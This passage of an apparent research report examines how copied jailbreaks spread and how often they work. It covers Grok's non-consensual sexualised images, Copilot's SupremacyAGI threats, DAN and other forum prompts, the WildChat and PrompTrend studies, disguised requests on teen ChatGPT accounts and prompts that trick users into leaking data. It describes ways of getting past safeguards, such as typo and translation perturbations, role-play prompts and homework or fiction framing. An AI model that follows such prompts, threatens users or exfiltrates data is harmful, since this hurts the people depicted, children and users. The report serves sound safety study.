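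AI Forensics' later brief reports the same data less precisely. It describes all 50,000 posts as requests for images, although the first report put image requests at a quarter or more. It also says that 83% of requesters appeared male, but that figure covers only the 30% or so whose profile picture showed a face. A check of first names gave a similar result, but for a similarly small share of users.

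### The restrictions and what got past them

X first limited image generation to paying users, on 8 or 9 January depending on the source. According to AI Forensics, verified users made 22% of the images before the limit and virtually all of them afterwards. In mid-January X said it would no longer let anyone use Grok's account to make images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis.

The share of images showing people in minimal attire fell from about half to below 10% by 13–14 January. AI Forensics takes this as a sign that X had added some safeguards. X may have introduced them before announcing them, but the drop came so early that the paywall could also have contributed by changing who made requests.

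The new rule had gaps from the start. Conger and colleagues found that Grok's account now mostly ignored requests to put women in bikinis but would still put them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The rule did not cover Grok's own app or website. AI Forensics examined 2,000 conversations with Grok outside X and found that the great majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. In its brief, AI Forensics does not explain how it chose the conversations, so they are a poor guide to typical use, but they show that Grok could still produce such content.

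Reuters found in tests that Grok still made sexualised images of people when the user had said in the prompt that those people did not consent, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). Nobody had to infer the user's intent from ambiguous wording.

In June 2026, WIRED found explicit AI images of famous women among the public creations on Grok's image tool, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. xAI took down the links WIRED had found.

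### Regulators, lawsuits and blame

Governments moved quickly in January. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that India's technology ministry ordered X to remove unlawful content and punish "offending users". France widened an existing investigation into X, California's attorney general opened one into xAI, and the European Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of the year.

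Final decisions have taken much longer. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January but did not reach the stage of deciding whether X had broken the law until October. The European Commission's investigation was still open in early December, when an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed a new rule. The Digital Services Act already required X to assess the risks its services create, but X did not assess Grok in any of its three annual reports. In one report, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item".

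Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies on 23 November under their consumer protection laws. AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026) reports Virginia's allegation that Grok's published system prompt, the standing instructions that guide the model, included the instruction to "assume good intent". Virginia also alleges that users openly traded jailbreaks to get past Grok's few limits, and that the companies were slow to respond.

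The company blames users. It said that people who tried to make such material with Grok's image tool were "working aggressively to circumvent our safeguards" (Dupré, *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*, 2026). It has sued at least three users, the first in July. Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) treats that first case as an attempt to shift responsibility.

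The company also reports users to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for reports of child abuse material. According to Dupré, the center says more than 90% of the company's reports are useless because they lack key information. This is a serious weakness because the company says the right answer is to prosecute individuals.

### Who got around what

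AI Forensics says that users "did not need to circumvent the system", and this is well supported for the public replies on X, where Grok complied with huge numbers of plain requests. The company's statement concerns sexual images of minors and explicit images of real people made with its image tool, and some users may well have relied on jailbreaks to make those. If Virginia is right about the open trade in jailbreaks, those users were also copying adversarial prompts, but they wanted the prohibited result and knew they were getting around a safeguard.

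It is harder to decide whether anyone bypassed a safeguard in Copilot's case. Microsoft presumably trained its chatbot not to threaten people, and the SupremacyAGI prompt led it to make threats. But the user had asked for equality and friendship. Judged by that request, the text is an edge-case prompt, though its author may have meant it as a jailbreak.

The two trends also harmed different people. Copilot's threats reached the person who had pasted the prompt, who could close the window and was probably laughing in most cases. Grok's undressed pictures appeared under a stranger's photo, where that person's followers could see them. Conger and colleagues quote one woman who wrote to Grok, "I didn't give you my permission."

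An instruction to assume good intent would have been about right for the people running the Copilot prompt, but it was a terrible rule for requests to undress someone in a photo. Even a user who thought it was all a joke, and who had just seen the owner of X post a picture of himself in a bikini, did not have permission from the person pictured. A safeguard could refuse to undress real people regardless of the user's intent.

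### What press reports can establish

It is well established that the SupremacyAGI prompt worked, since many users posted similar replies and Microsoft confirmed the problem when it could have denied it. How often it worked is unknown. A reporter tried Copilot for IBTimes UK's *Users Report Terrifying Responses from Microsoft's Copilot, Raising Alarm Bells* and got nothing like the reported answers. Microsoft may have fixed the fault by then, the reporter may have used different wording, or the prompt may have worked only some of the time.

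The number of articles is a poor measure of the amount of evidence. Much of the coverage of SupremacyAGI repeats one statement emailed to Futurism and reuses screenshots from Reddit and X. The two state lawsuits over Grok rely heavily on earlier news investigations, so a claim that appears in both a complaint and a newspaper may come from a single source.

Outsiders could count Grok's images because Grok posted them publicly. Copilot's conversations were private, so outsiders saw only the ones users thought worth posting. Microsoft could presumably work out how many accounts entered the SupremacyAGI text and how many received a threat, but it has told the press only of "a small number of prompts".

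Press reports reveal even less about what the people who ran the prompts knew. Fraser, unusually, told a reporter how he wrote his prompt, and he contradicted the company's description of it. The user who mentioned post-traumatic stress disorder did not reply to Bloomberg. Microsoft's logs alone could not show what users knew, because they would not record who had seen a screenshot on Reddit before pasting the text.

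## How shared jailbreaks travel and how often copied ones work

Press reports can show that a prompt worked for somebody, but they rarely show how many people ran it or how often it failed. Some researchers have collected jailbreaks from forums, where they can count the people who post them, and tested the prompts on models. Others have looked for the same prompts in logs of real conversations, where they can count the people who run them. The largest studies of both kinds use data from 2023 and early 2024, so their success rates are for models that companies have since replaced. Their findings about how people share and copy prompts are probably less outdated.

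### The rise of "Do Anything Now"

"Do Anything Now" (DAN) is the best-documented copied jailbreak. It tells the chatbot to play a character with no rules, and in some versions the character loses points for refusing. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) traced the prompt's spread as part of a large study of jailbreak sharing. The earliest copy in the study's collection appeared on 8 January 2023 in a Reddit forum for sharing prompts. About a month later, variants began to appear in other Reddit forums and on the chat platform Discord.

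By March, DAN dominated the discussion of jailbreaks on Reddit. *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* (2023) searched 56,409 posts from the forum r/ChatGPT and 9,815 from r/OpenAI for five terms related to jailbreaks and prompt injection, and most of the matches concerned DAN. Counting words is crude, because a post that mentions DAN may be a joke or a complaint, and the search may have picked up people called Dan. But these were general forums about ChatGPT, so an ordinary reader could easily have come across the prompt without looking for a jailbreak.

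Alex Albert's website Jailbreak Chat made choosing a prompt even easier. It ranked prompts by upvotes minus downvotes, and by 9 June 2023 one called "Dev Mode v2" was at the top (*JailbreaksOverTime*, 2025). Albert also had a newsletter with several thousand followers (Fortune, 2023).

The last prompt from the original DAN family in Shen and colleagues' collection dates from October 2023. They suggest that OpenAI's repeated patches may have ended the family, but people kept using its approach. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) analyses a challenge in which people competed to make a model break its rules. Excluding one unusually easy task, DAN-style prompts succeeded in 31.8% of the conversations that used them. Contestants could adapt a prompt and combine it with other tricks, so this result is weak evidence of what happens when someone pastes an old copy into a current chatbot.

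### Who posts jailbreaks, and where

Shen and colleagues gathered 15,140 prompts that people had shared between December 2022 and December 2023. Their 14 sources were three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three prompt websites and two existing datasets. They classified 1,405 of the prompts, about 9%, as jailbreaks.

The researchers identified jailbreaks mostly by labels that users had attached, such as "Jailbreak" or "Bypass". Three people then checked a sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost perfectly on which were jailbreaks. This method works well for prompts shared openly as jailbreaks, but it is more likely to miss one posted as a trick for getting better answers, which is the kind that people are especially likely to run unknowingly. The total of 1,405 is the sum of the figures for the 14 sources, so a prompt posted in two places may be counted twice.

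The researchers linked the jailbreaks to 803 accounts, and 632 of them (78.7%) had shared only one. They conclude that most people sharing jailbreaks were amateurs. That is plausible, but a single post can also come from a skilled author using a throwaway account or from someone passing on a prompt they found elsewhere, and the study does not separate authors from sharers.

The researchers found 28 accounts that had worked on jailbreaks for more than 100 days and shared nine each on average. The most active, a Discord account, refined and shared 36 jailbreaks over about eight months and quickly adapted prompts for GPT-3.5 to newer models.

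None of these figures shows how many people ran the prompts, and the study had no way to measure that. The forum r/ChatGPT had 2.3 million accounts at the time, and only 147 of them posted a jailbreak that ended up in the collection. Many other readers presumably tried the prompts, since the comments under jailbreak posts were often about whether they worked.

The researchers also grouped the jailbreaks into 131 families with similar wording. Most families had fewer than nine prompts, and these lasted 42 days on average and involved two accounts, while the larger ones lasted 208 days and involved 24 accounts. Jailbreaks usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached the prompt websites an average of 23 days later.

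A 23-day head start would help a company trying to block a prompt before it spreads, but the figure covers only the places the researchers watched, which did not include TikTok or private messages. A prompt may have been circulating elsewhere before it reached Reddit, and it may reach a mass audience on TikTok much faster than it reaches a specialist website.

Shen and colleagues found that some posters on Discord explicitly asked others not to share prompts on public platforms, so that companies would not detect them. One family of prompts, which the researchers call "Anarchy", took 109 days to get from Discord to the websites and 142 days to get to Reddit. The prompts that ordinary users come across are not a random sample of the jailbreaks that exist, because some of the people with the most effective ones have a reason to keep them private.

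Until August 2023, Reddit and Discord supplied at least 62% of each month's jailbreaks. From September, websites supplied more than 75%. The growth of one site, FlowGPT, probably explains much of the shift, because the study followed only three websites and Jailbreak Chat had stopped adding prompts in May.

The change still matters because a website can hide the prompt from the person running it. AIPRM, a browser extension that then had about a million users, let people run ready-made prompts directly. Shen and colleagues also saw people package a jailbreak with a model and release the two as a kind of service. Users of such a service may never see the text of the jailbreak.

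### Forums since 2023

Reddit's main jailbreak forum, r/ChatGPTJailbreak, had about 13,500 accounts when Shen and colleagues studied it. According to PiunikaWeb (2025), it had more than 229,000 by 18 December 2025, the day Reddit banned it. At the same time, X was changing its rules to make jailbreaking a punishable offence. Membership is only a rough guide to how many people use jailbreaks, since members may not run any prompts and non-members can copy them.

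The Star (2025), a Kenyan newspaper retelling a WIRED investigation, says the banned forum had become a hub for prompts that made Google's Gemini change the clothing in photos. In one case, a user posted a photo of a woman in a sari and asked others to put her in a bikini. Another user replied with a deepfake, so the first user did not have to run a prompt.

*It Takes a Forum* (2026) looked more closely at people who make sexual images of others without their consent. On 4chan, an anonymous message board, they mainly discussed downloadable models and jailbroken general-purpose ones. On Reddit, people mostly promoted commercial tools. The Reddit analysis covered only those tools, so it does not show how many jailbreak prompts were also circulating there. The 4chan discussion was specifically for making these images, so people who copied a jailbreak from it would have known what they were getting.

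### How well the posted prompts worked in 2023

Shen and colleagues also tested 55 of the jailbreaks, five from each of the 11 largest families. They combined each one with 390 questions that OpenAI's rules barred ChatGPT from answering, and asked every question five times. They counted an attempt as successful only if the model answered the question, so a general description of the subject was not enough.

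They repeated the test on three versions of GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT at the time.

| Version of GPT-3.5 | No jailbreak | Average of the 55 jailbreaks | Most effective jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

The figures without a jailbreak are high because ChatGPT would already discuss some of the 13 subjects the questions covered. In March it answered 96.7% of the political lobbying questions without a jailbreak, and jailbreaks reduced that to 89.6%. They made far more difference to questions about illegal activity, raising the success rate from 5.3% to 51.7%.

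Popularity was a poor guide to whether a prompt worked. The researchers tested another 129 jailbreaks from the smaller families, which had reached far fewer people. These succeeded 64.4% of the time on the March version, only about four percentage points below the average for the large families.

By November, the success rate had fallen below 10% for 39 of the 55 jailbreaks, or about 71%. OpenAI had not announced a new safeguard, but the researchers found good evidence of one. When they combined the failed jailbreaks with harmless questions, such as the sum of one and one, the model still refused to answer, so it was probably reacting to the jailbreak rather than the question.

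On the November version, a prohibited question got an answer about 42% of the time on its own and about 10% with an average jailbreak attached. Someone who pasted in a well-known jailbreak was therefore usually less likely to get an answer than someone who just asked. People who copied a jailbreak but wanted nothing prohibited could also be refused for no obvious reason.

However, the safeguard was easy to get around. The researchers altered the jailbreaks by translating them into Chinese and back, asking another model to paraphrase them, and adding random typos. Typos in 10% of the words raised the success rate of the most effective jailbreak from 47.7% to 85.7% and the average for all the jailbreaks from 10.3% to 27.9%. Typos in only 5% of the words raised the average more, to 38.8%.

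These figures apply to someone who keeps trying. With typos in 10% of the words, it took an average of three altered versions to beat the most effective jailbreak's original score, and almost ten to beat the average jailbreak's. A single accidental typo would often make no difference. But when thousands of people share a prompt and many change it, they unintentionally run much the same experiment. A version that gets past the safeguard will then attract more attention than those that fail.

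Three unmodified jailbreaks from the smaller families, two from Discord and one from FlowGPT, still succeeded more than 80% of the time on the November version. OpenAI may not have come across them.

All of these results come from questions that GPT-4 wrote and the researchers reviewed. They show what a jailbreak could do for someone who wanted a prohibited answer, but not what people actually used jailbreaks to ask.

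### Copied jailbreaks in a million chats

The best evidence about real use comes from *WILDCHAT* (2024), for which Zhao, Ren and colleagues gave the public free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for permission to record and publish the conversations. The access ran from April 2023 to the end of April 2024, and users did not need an account. The published collection contains about 1.04 million conversations from 204,736 IP addresses.

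Many of the jailbreaks in these conversations were exact copies of prompts circulating online. Zhao and colleagues counted the runs and users for each of the seven most prominent ones, using IP addresses as a stand-in for users. The runs-per-user column below is calculated from those counts.

| Prompt | Runs | Users | Runs per user | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narotica | 3,903 | 211 | 18.5 | 61.82% |
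| Do Anything Now | 2,337 | 531 | 4.4 | 15.83% |
| NsfwGPT | 1,684 | 294 | 5.7 | 68.34% |
| EroticaChan | 883 | 88 | 10.0 | 65.91% |
| 4chan user | 408 | 56 | 7.3 | 60.78% |
| Alphabreak | 356 | 72 | 4.9 | 38.42% |
| JailMommy | 274 | 45 | 6.1 | 71.16% |

DAN had by far the most users and by far the lowest success rate. Narotica had fewer than half as many users, but they ran it an average of about 18 times each. It seems that many people tried the famous DAN prompt a few times, while a smaller group found a sexual prompt that suited them and kept using it. But a few very heavy users could account for most of Narotica's runs, so the averages could be misleading.

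The table shows a low success rate for DAN, but it can count a run as a failure even when the user got the answer they wanted. Zhao and colleagues counted a run as successful only when at least one of two automated tools flagged the chatbot's reply as toxic or otherwise unsafe. If someone pasted in DAN and asked who will win the World Cup, ChatGPT might drop its usual caution and name a team. That answer isn't toxic or unsafe, so neither tool should flag it, and the run would count as a failure.

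The tools can also miss answers that really are prohibited. For example, they might not flag tax fraud instructions written in polite, businesslike language. But they are good at detecting sexual material, so the high success rates for sexual-story prompts such as Narotica, NsfwGPT and EroticaChan partly reflect their subject.

Shen and colleagues' experiments suggest that this effect could be large. They asked only prohibited questions, yet just 0.01% of the replies to prompts from the original DAN family were toxic, compared with more than 22% for a family that told the model to swear in every sentence. Their threshold was stricter than WildChat's, and their tool detected toxic language, while one of the WildChat tools also detects subjects such as violence. Even so, a jailbreak from the DAN family could clearly get prohibited answers without producing much that a toxicity detector would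 flag.

Another possibility is that OpenAI had patched DAN, which was an obvious target as the best-known jailbreak. The share of toxic chatbot replies in WildChat fell sharply after June 2023, and Zhao and colleagues attribute this mainly to an update from OpenAI. But in Shen and colleagues' tests, the June version of GPT-3.5 was almost as easy to jailbreak as the March version. Jailbreak success rates dropped sharply with the November version, which WildChat never used. About 71% of WildChat's conversations ran on the March and June versions.

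So patching probably isn't the whole explanation, though DAN could have stopped working long before other jailbreaks did. How the study measured success probably explains much of the gap, and the number of people who ran DAN without wanting anything prohibited might too. The published table doesn't show how much each of these contributed. The conversations are public, so a researcher could sort the 2,337 DAN runs by what people asked, which would give the first real count of harmless and harmful uses of a viral jailbreak.

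The sample has biases in both directions. A free chatbot that requires no account will attract people who don't want their own accounts banned. An automated check flagged 6.05% of user messages in WildChat as unsafe, about twice the share it flagged in another large collection of public chats. But people knew that the researchers would publish their conversations, which must have deterred some. Internet addresses are also an imperfect way to count people, since a household can share one address and one person can use several.

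With those caveats, the seven jailbreaks together had at most 1,297 users, or about 0.6% of all the addresses. More people could have run a copied jailbreak, because this count leaves out less common jailbreaks and may leave out reworded copies of these seven.

### A broader count with a looser definition

*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) combines WildChat with five other collections, for a total of 2.2 million conversations, and reports 36,288 successful jailbreaks and 73,941 unsuccessful ones. These counts measure something different from the figures missing from WildChat's table.

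The researchers called a conversation a successful jailbreak if both the user and the chatbot were toxic, and an unsuccessful one if only the user was. They chose this definition because intent is hard to measure in real conversations. It counts swearing at a chatbot and getting a polite reply as an unsuccessful jailbreak, but doesn't count politely pasting in the DAN prompt and asking about football. The figures are therefore better understood as a count of toxic chats than of jailbreaks.

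The definition also weakens their main finding that jailbreaks are no more complex than ordinary conversations. They compared the two on measures such as vocabulary, readability and predictability, and most of the differences were negligible. They conclude that users are "stuck" at a certain level of complexity. But Shen and colleagues, who studied prompts that people had labelled as jailbreaks, found them to be about one and a half times as long as regular prompts. A long, elaborate jailbreak could easily go unnoticed among tens of thousands of short, rude messages.

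Creo and colleagues identify an important risk. Even if most users cannot invent a sophisticated jailbreak, they could copy one that a researcher has published. The complexity of a copied prompt is therefore some evidence of its author's skill, but almost none of the skill of the person running it.

### Tests on models from 2024 and 2025

*PrompTrend* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) is a more recent test of prompts from online communities. Between January and May 2025, the researchers' software collected 352 candidates, of which 198 remained after they removed unreadable files and near-duplicates. Of these, 43% came from Discord, 31% from Reddit, 18% from the code-sharing site GitHub and 8% from security forums. The software also monitored X, but none of the 198 came from there. The collection therefore represents enthusiasts' forums much better than the viral posts that most people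 see.

The researchers tested 71 altered versions of each prompt on nine models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The models clearly produced harmful content in 2.0% of attempts, refused in 52.9%, and gave ambiguous or partly compliant replies in 44.9%. Success rates ranged from 0.6% for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet.

This 2.0% and the 68.5% from March 2023 measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that shared jailbreaks have almost stopped working, although models had probably become harder to jailbreak. The 2.0% is an average across all 71 versions, with alterations that included translating the prompts, putting them into code and adding emotional appeals. Some of these changes would have helped a prompt and others must have ruined it, so the average is not the success rate for someone who pastes in a copied prompt unchanged. A large share of the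 replies were also ambiguous, so a looser definition of success could give a higher figure.

Some of the study's numbers don't fit together. With 198 prompts, 71 versions and nine models, there should have been 126,522 tests. The researchers report 199,368 and say the difference comes from repeating failed requests. But 199,368 is exactly the total for 312 prompts, which is how many they had before removing near-duplicates. They probably tested the duplicates too, which would give extra weight to prompts that turned up several times.

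The paper also gives success rates of 11.3% for prompts it rates low risk and 16.9% for those it rates moderate risk, although the overall rate is only 2.0%. These higher figures come from 22,152 tests, exactly one ninth of the total, so a test probably counts as successful here if any of the nine models produced harmful content. If so, these figures may be more relevant to a viral prompt than the overall rate, because people will try a popular prompt on whatever chatbot they use.

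Someone who copies a prompt from a friend's screenshot may get a very different result on another company's chatbot. Only 16.9% of the alterations succeeded more than 2% of the time on models from both companies. In 2023, by contrast, Shen and colleagues found five jailbreaks that worked more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, though those models came from the same company.

Gasmi and colleagues designed their system to follow prompts as they spread, but this study covers only a single period. Their diagram of a jailbreak moving from forums to GitHub, Discord and finally Reddit is hypothetical, so it doesn't update the 23-day delay from 2023. The study also includes only public forums in English, and Gasmi and colleagues acknowledge that more sophisticated prompts may circulate in private.

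### What runners believed

No survey appears to have asked people who ran a copied jailbreak what they thought it was or expected it to do. This is a serious gap, because researchers cannot tell from forum posts or chat logs how many of them did so unknowingly.

The closest evidence comes from *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025). In June and July 2024, they surveyed 906 British adults who used a chatbot at least once a week. About 28% of those who answered the question said they had tried to get a chatbot to produce something it had refused. Respondents could give more than one reason. Slightly more than half of this group mentioned exploring the chatbot's limits, and about as many mentioned entertainment or looking for specific information.

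Grosse and Ebert define jailbreaking so broadly that someone who politely rephrased a question after a mistaken refusal would count. One respondent said that the chatbot had misunderstood and that they had done nothing wrong. Another was writing a book and wanted help with a gory scene. Grosse and Ebert wonder whether "exploring a new technology" would often be a better description.

The survey's question order also excluded most people who ran jailbreaks unknowingly. The first question was whether a chatbot had ever refused a task, and only people who said yes went on to the question about getting around a refusal. Someone who copied a jailbreak from TikTok and got an answer straight away would never have seen a refusal, so they would have said no and not been counted. The survey therefore can't provide even a rough estimate of how many people run jailbreaks without realising it.

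Interviews provide more detail about motives, but mostly those of people who know what they are doing. *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023) draws on 28 interviews with people who deliberately tried to make language models misbehave. Their main motives were curiosity, fun and concern about the technology, along with professional and social reasons, and the study describes their activity as non-malicious. People who agree to a long interview about attacking chatbots probably include few criminals and few people who pasted in one prompt because it looked funny.

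*RICoTA* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) provides some similar evidence from outside the English-speaking world, with 609 test prompts built from conversations that users had posted on a Korean forum similar to Reddit. The users had been testing a social chatbot or playing games with it, and the researchers were also concerned about people who tried to "tame" such chatbots or start sexual conversations with them. Users chose which conversations to post, so the collection probably favours funny and shocking ones. It shows what people were willing to share, but not whether they had copied their prompts or understood them.

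Many people may not know that jailbreaks are possible. *Don't Listen To Me* (2024) describes an experiment in which 92 people tried to jailbreak models. Afterward, 33 of them volunteered in open comments that they were astonished it could be done, and others may have been surprised without mentioning it. A person who doesn't know that a safeguard can fail has little reason to suspect that a page of strange instructions might be designed to defeat one.

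Putting other people's text into a chatbot is common. In Grosse and Ebert's survey, about a third of people who used chatbots at work had given them text they had not written, as had 30% of those who used them in their free time. Most of it was probably ordinary material such as emails and articles, but Grosse and Ebert did not ask whether any of it was a prompt, or whether people had read it before pasting it in.

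## What non-experts can do, and how they can be deceived

In an experiment, unlike in chat logs, researchers can ask people what they know about jailbreaks and then watch what they do. *Don't Listen To Me*, by Yu, Liu and colleagues, reports a 2023 experiment of this kind with 92 people and GPT-3.5. Participants who knew little about jailbreaks could often write one that worked, but the experiment didn't test what happens when they copy one.

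### Writing a jailbreak in 2023

Yu and colleagues recruited 92 people through social media and word of mouth and paid each with a $15 gift card. All had used ChatGPT before, and 83 were 35 or younger. They rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking from 1 to 10. The researchers called the half who scored 1 to 5 novices and the half who scored 6 to 10 "experts", though relatively few of the experts rated themselves 8 or higher.

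Participants had to get GPT-3.5 to help with a believable fake news story in as much detail as possible. They could make as many attempts as they liked, each in a new conversation. Half of the novices and half of the experts could also use ChatGPT to help write their prompts. The researchers explained what a jailbreak was but showed no examples. Human reviewers then scored each reply from 0, for a refusal, to 3, for a detailed answer.

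Experts were more likely to get a 2 or a 3 and to succeed in several ways, while some novices never got past a refusal. Experience probably helped, although the paper reports no statistical test of the difference.

Of the 46 novices, 39 began by typing the forbidden request unchanged, compared with 11 of the 46 experts, and it failed every time. Then 21 of the novices made small changes, such as telling the model to override its restrictions, and those failed too.

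Novices who kept going often found approaches of their own, and their prompts were more varied than the experts'. One was to present the request as a way to protect someone. Everyone who tried this got at least one detailed reply, and the researchers describe the approach as a new pattern.

The experts relied much more on other people's work. According to the paper, 41 of them imitated existing jailbreaks, often reusing names such as "DAN". It gives this as 95.3%, but 41 out of 46 is 89%, so one of the figures is wrong. Either way, most people in the group that did best were drawing on jailbreaks they remembered. This is some evidence that borrowing helps, but the experts also knew more in general, and the study can't separate the two effects.

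Help from ChatGPT made no statistically significant difference. With only 46 people on each side of that comparison, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

Fake news was also fairly easy to obtain. In separate tests, the researchers divided jailbreaks from the internet into five types and measured how often each type avoided a refusal. The five types averaged between 31% and 40% for questions about misinformation, but only between 4% and 16% for requests for explicit content. Novices would probably have done worse on a different task.

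### What a finished prompt adds

To measure how much copying helps, researchers would need to give some novices a finished jailbreak and ask others to write their own. Yu and colleagues didn't do this, but other parts of their work give an idea of the effect.

Copying a prompt that already works saves a lot of failed attempts. The researchers later reused 766 failed prompts from the experiment, so the participants must have failed more than eight times each on average.

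Most of the prompts in circulation weren't very effective. Yu and colleagues collected 448 jailbreaks from websites and forums, leaving out those with negative votes, and tested them with prohibited questions on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2. The average success rate was between 20% and 29%, depending on the type of jailbreak. Four prompts, which the researchers called universal jailbreaks, avoided a refusal more than half the time on average across all the questions and all three models.

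Even the four best prompts may have been less useful than this sounds. The researchers counted any reply that wasn't an outright refusal as a success, even if it contained no real information. They also scored the best of five replies to each question, and report that the average for these four prompts was above 1 on the scale of 0 to 3, where 1 means the reply contained little or nothing of use. A person who copied one of these prompts had a good chance of avoiding a refusal but a smaller chance of getting a detailed answer.

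A copied prompt could also still work after the person sharing it makes some careless edits. The researchers changed the most effective of the four prompts one part at a time. Renaming its characters made little difference, and shortening its main instructions kept much of the effect, but removing either of two central passages cut the success rate by almost half.

Longer prompts succeeded slightly more often, with a weak correlation of about 0.2. The collected jailbreaks averaged 293 words. Many people would skim a text that long before pasting it, if they read it at all, so the extra length that helps a jailbreak work also makes it harder for the person running it to see what it does.

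Software can also do some of a prompt author's work. The researchers built a program in which one AI model rewrote a failed prompt while another scored the result, for up to 100 rounds. It turned 729 of the 766 failures, about 95%, into prompts that produced a fake news story. The 37 exceptions were short, simple requests from early in people's attempts. A novice with such a program would not need to find a good prompt on a forum or know why the new version worked.

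OpenAI and Google have since replaced all three models.

### Simple disguises on teenagers' accounts

A test from late 2026 suggests that some very simple tricks still work. The Center for Countering Digital Harm, formerly the Center for Countering Digital Hate, is the group that counted Grok's sexualised images. In November it published *Safety Not Found*, a report on what ChatGPT tells children.

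Researchers set up four ChatGPT accounts in the UK, Ireland, the US and Canada, with birth dates that made the users 13, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Generated a Zero-Calorie Meal Plan* (2026). They entered 120 prompts about suicide and self-harm, eating disorders and drug abuse, and judged 41% of the replies harmful. They then retried the prompts that had received safe replies, this time attempting to get around the safeguards, for instance by presenting the request as homework or fiction. This raised the harmful share to 82%.

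The 82% includes prompts that got harmful replies without any disguise. By these figures, about 71 of the 120 prompts got safe replies at first, and the researchers then got harmful replies to about 49 of those, or roughly seven in ten. They may have tried several disguises on the same request, so this isn't the chance that a single disguised prompt will succeed.

The definition of harm was broad, covering instructions, encouragement and other enabling information, as well as replies that presented the behaviour as positive or normal. A reply with a warning or a crisis line still counted as harmful if the rest of it met the definition. That is reasonable, since a child can ignore the warning, but the total therefore combines replies of very different seriousness.

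One of the harmful replies was a goodbye note to parents, which ChatGPT wrote within 57 seconds after the researchers called it a fiction exercise for homework. A 13-year-old with a real writing assignment might make a similar request without trying to get around any safeguards, and so might a child in serious danger. ChatGPT would have to use the rest of the conversation to tell them apart.

The researchers also linked each account to a parent's account to see whether ChatGPT would send alerts. The Irish parent received two and the British parent one, all about suicide and self-harm. The American and Canadian parents received none.

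The group is a campaigning organisation with a stake in the result. Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) includes the group's statement that its earlier research is helping Oregon's lawsuit against OpenAI. The group also chose the prompts, the disguises and the definition of harm, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute found similar problems when it tested more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI announced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that some protections worked, including the refusal of explicit sexual roleplay, but others failed and a few got worse. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputed the assessment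 and defended its process for linking accounts. OpenAI's objections concern the institute's work, so they don't address the findings in *Safety Not Found*.

It is hard to tell whether ChatGPT has improved since the center's previous test, in August 2025. PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* reports that the center classified more than half of 1,200 replies in that test as dangerous. The new figure, 41%, is lower, but it comes from a tenth as many prompts, and the two sets may not have been equally difficult.

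No real children took part in the 2026 test. The center's post about the report mentioned deaths to which ChatGPT allegedly contributed, including that of Adam Raine, a teenager. The test doesn't show how often teenagers disguise their requests, or whether they learn this from others. They wouldn't need to copy a long prompt, because a friend could tell them in one sentence to call a request homework.

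### Tricking people into entering a prompt

The testers in these studies knew they were trying to get past a safeguard. Someone deceived about a prompt may not realize they are doing this, and may lose private information instead of getting a forbidden answer.

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) anticipated this kind of deception. The paper is mainly about prompt injections hidden in web pages and emails, but a short passage covers tricking users into entering the instructions themselves. An attacker could persuade people to try a prompt in a language they can't read, with a line such as "You won't believe ChatGPT's answer to this prompt!" People advertise harmless prompts on social media in almost exactly the same way.

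Greshake and colleagues also cite an exploit that didn't require persuading the user. When a visitor copied text from the attacker's website, the site could add a malicious prompt to the copied text. A visitor who pasted it into ChatGPT without checking would enter the prompt too. Greshake and colleagues raise the foreign-language trick only as a possibility and describe no victims of it.

Reading the prompt wouldn't always help. Greshake and colleagues point out that a short first instruction can direct a model to fetch a longer one from somewhere else, so even a careful reader would see only the first. An attacker could also hide instructions in an image or encode them.

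In an older version of this scam, people paste computer code instead of a prompt. The scammer tells them to open their browser's developer console, a panel meant for programmers, and paste in code that will supposedly unlock a feature or show who has viewed their profile. The code runs with the access of whatever account they are logged in to, so it can post messages in their name or hand the account to the scammer.

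In November 2011, violent and pornographic pictures flooded Facebook, and the company said that spammers had tricked users into pasting malicious code into their browser's address bar. Facebook later added a warning that appears in the browser's developer console. Chrome and Firefox now make first-time users type a phrase before they can paste anything there.

A similar obstacle would work less well in a chatbot. Most people have no reason to open the console, so a warning there interrupts very few of them. But people routinely paste text into chatbots, and they would soon ignore a warning that appeared every time. A malicious prompt can also look like ordinary advice, without the technical appearance that makes some people hesitate before pasting code.

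In *Imprompter* (2024), Fu and colleagues used software to produce prompts that look like gibberish to a person but that a model follows as instructions. An attacker could offer such a prompt as a useful tool, for example to improve a job application. The person who pasted it in would see little or nothing unusual happen, while the chatbot picked out personal details from the conversation and sent them to the attacker.

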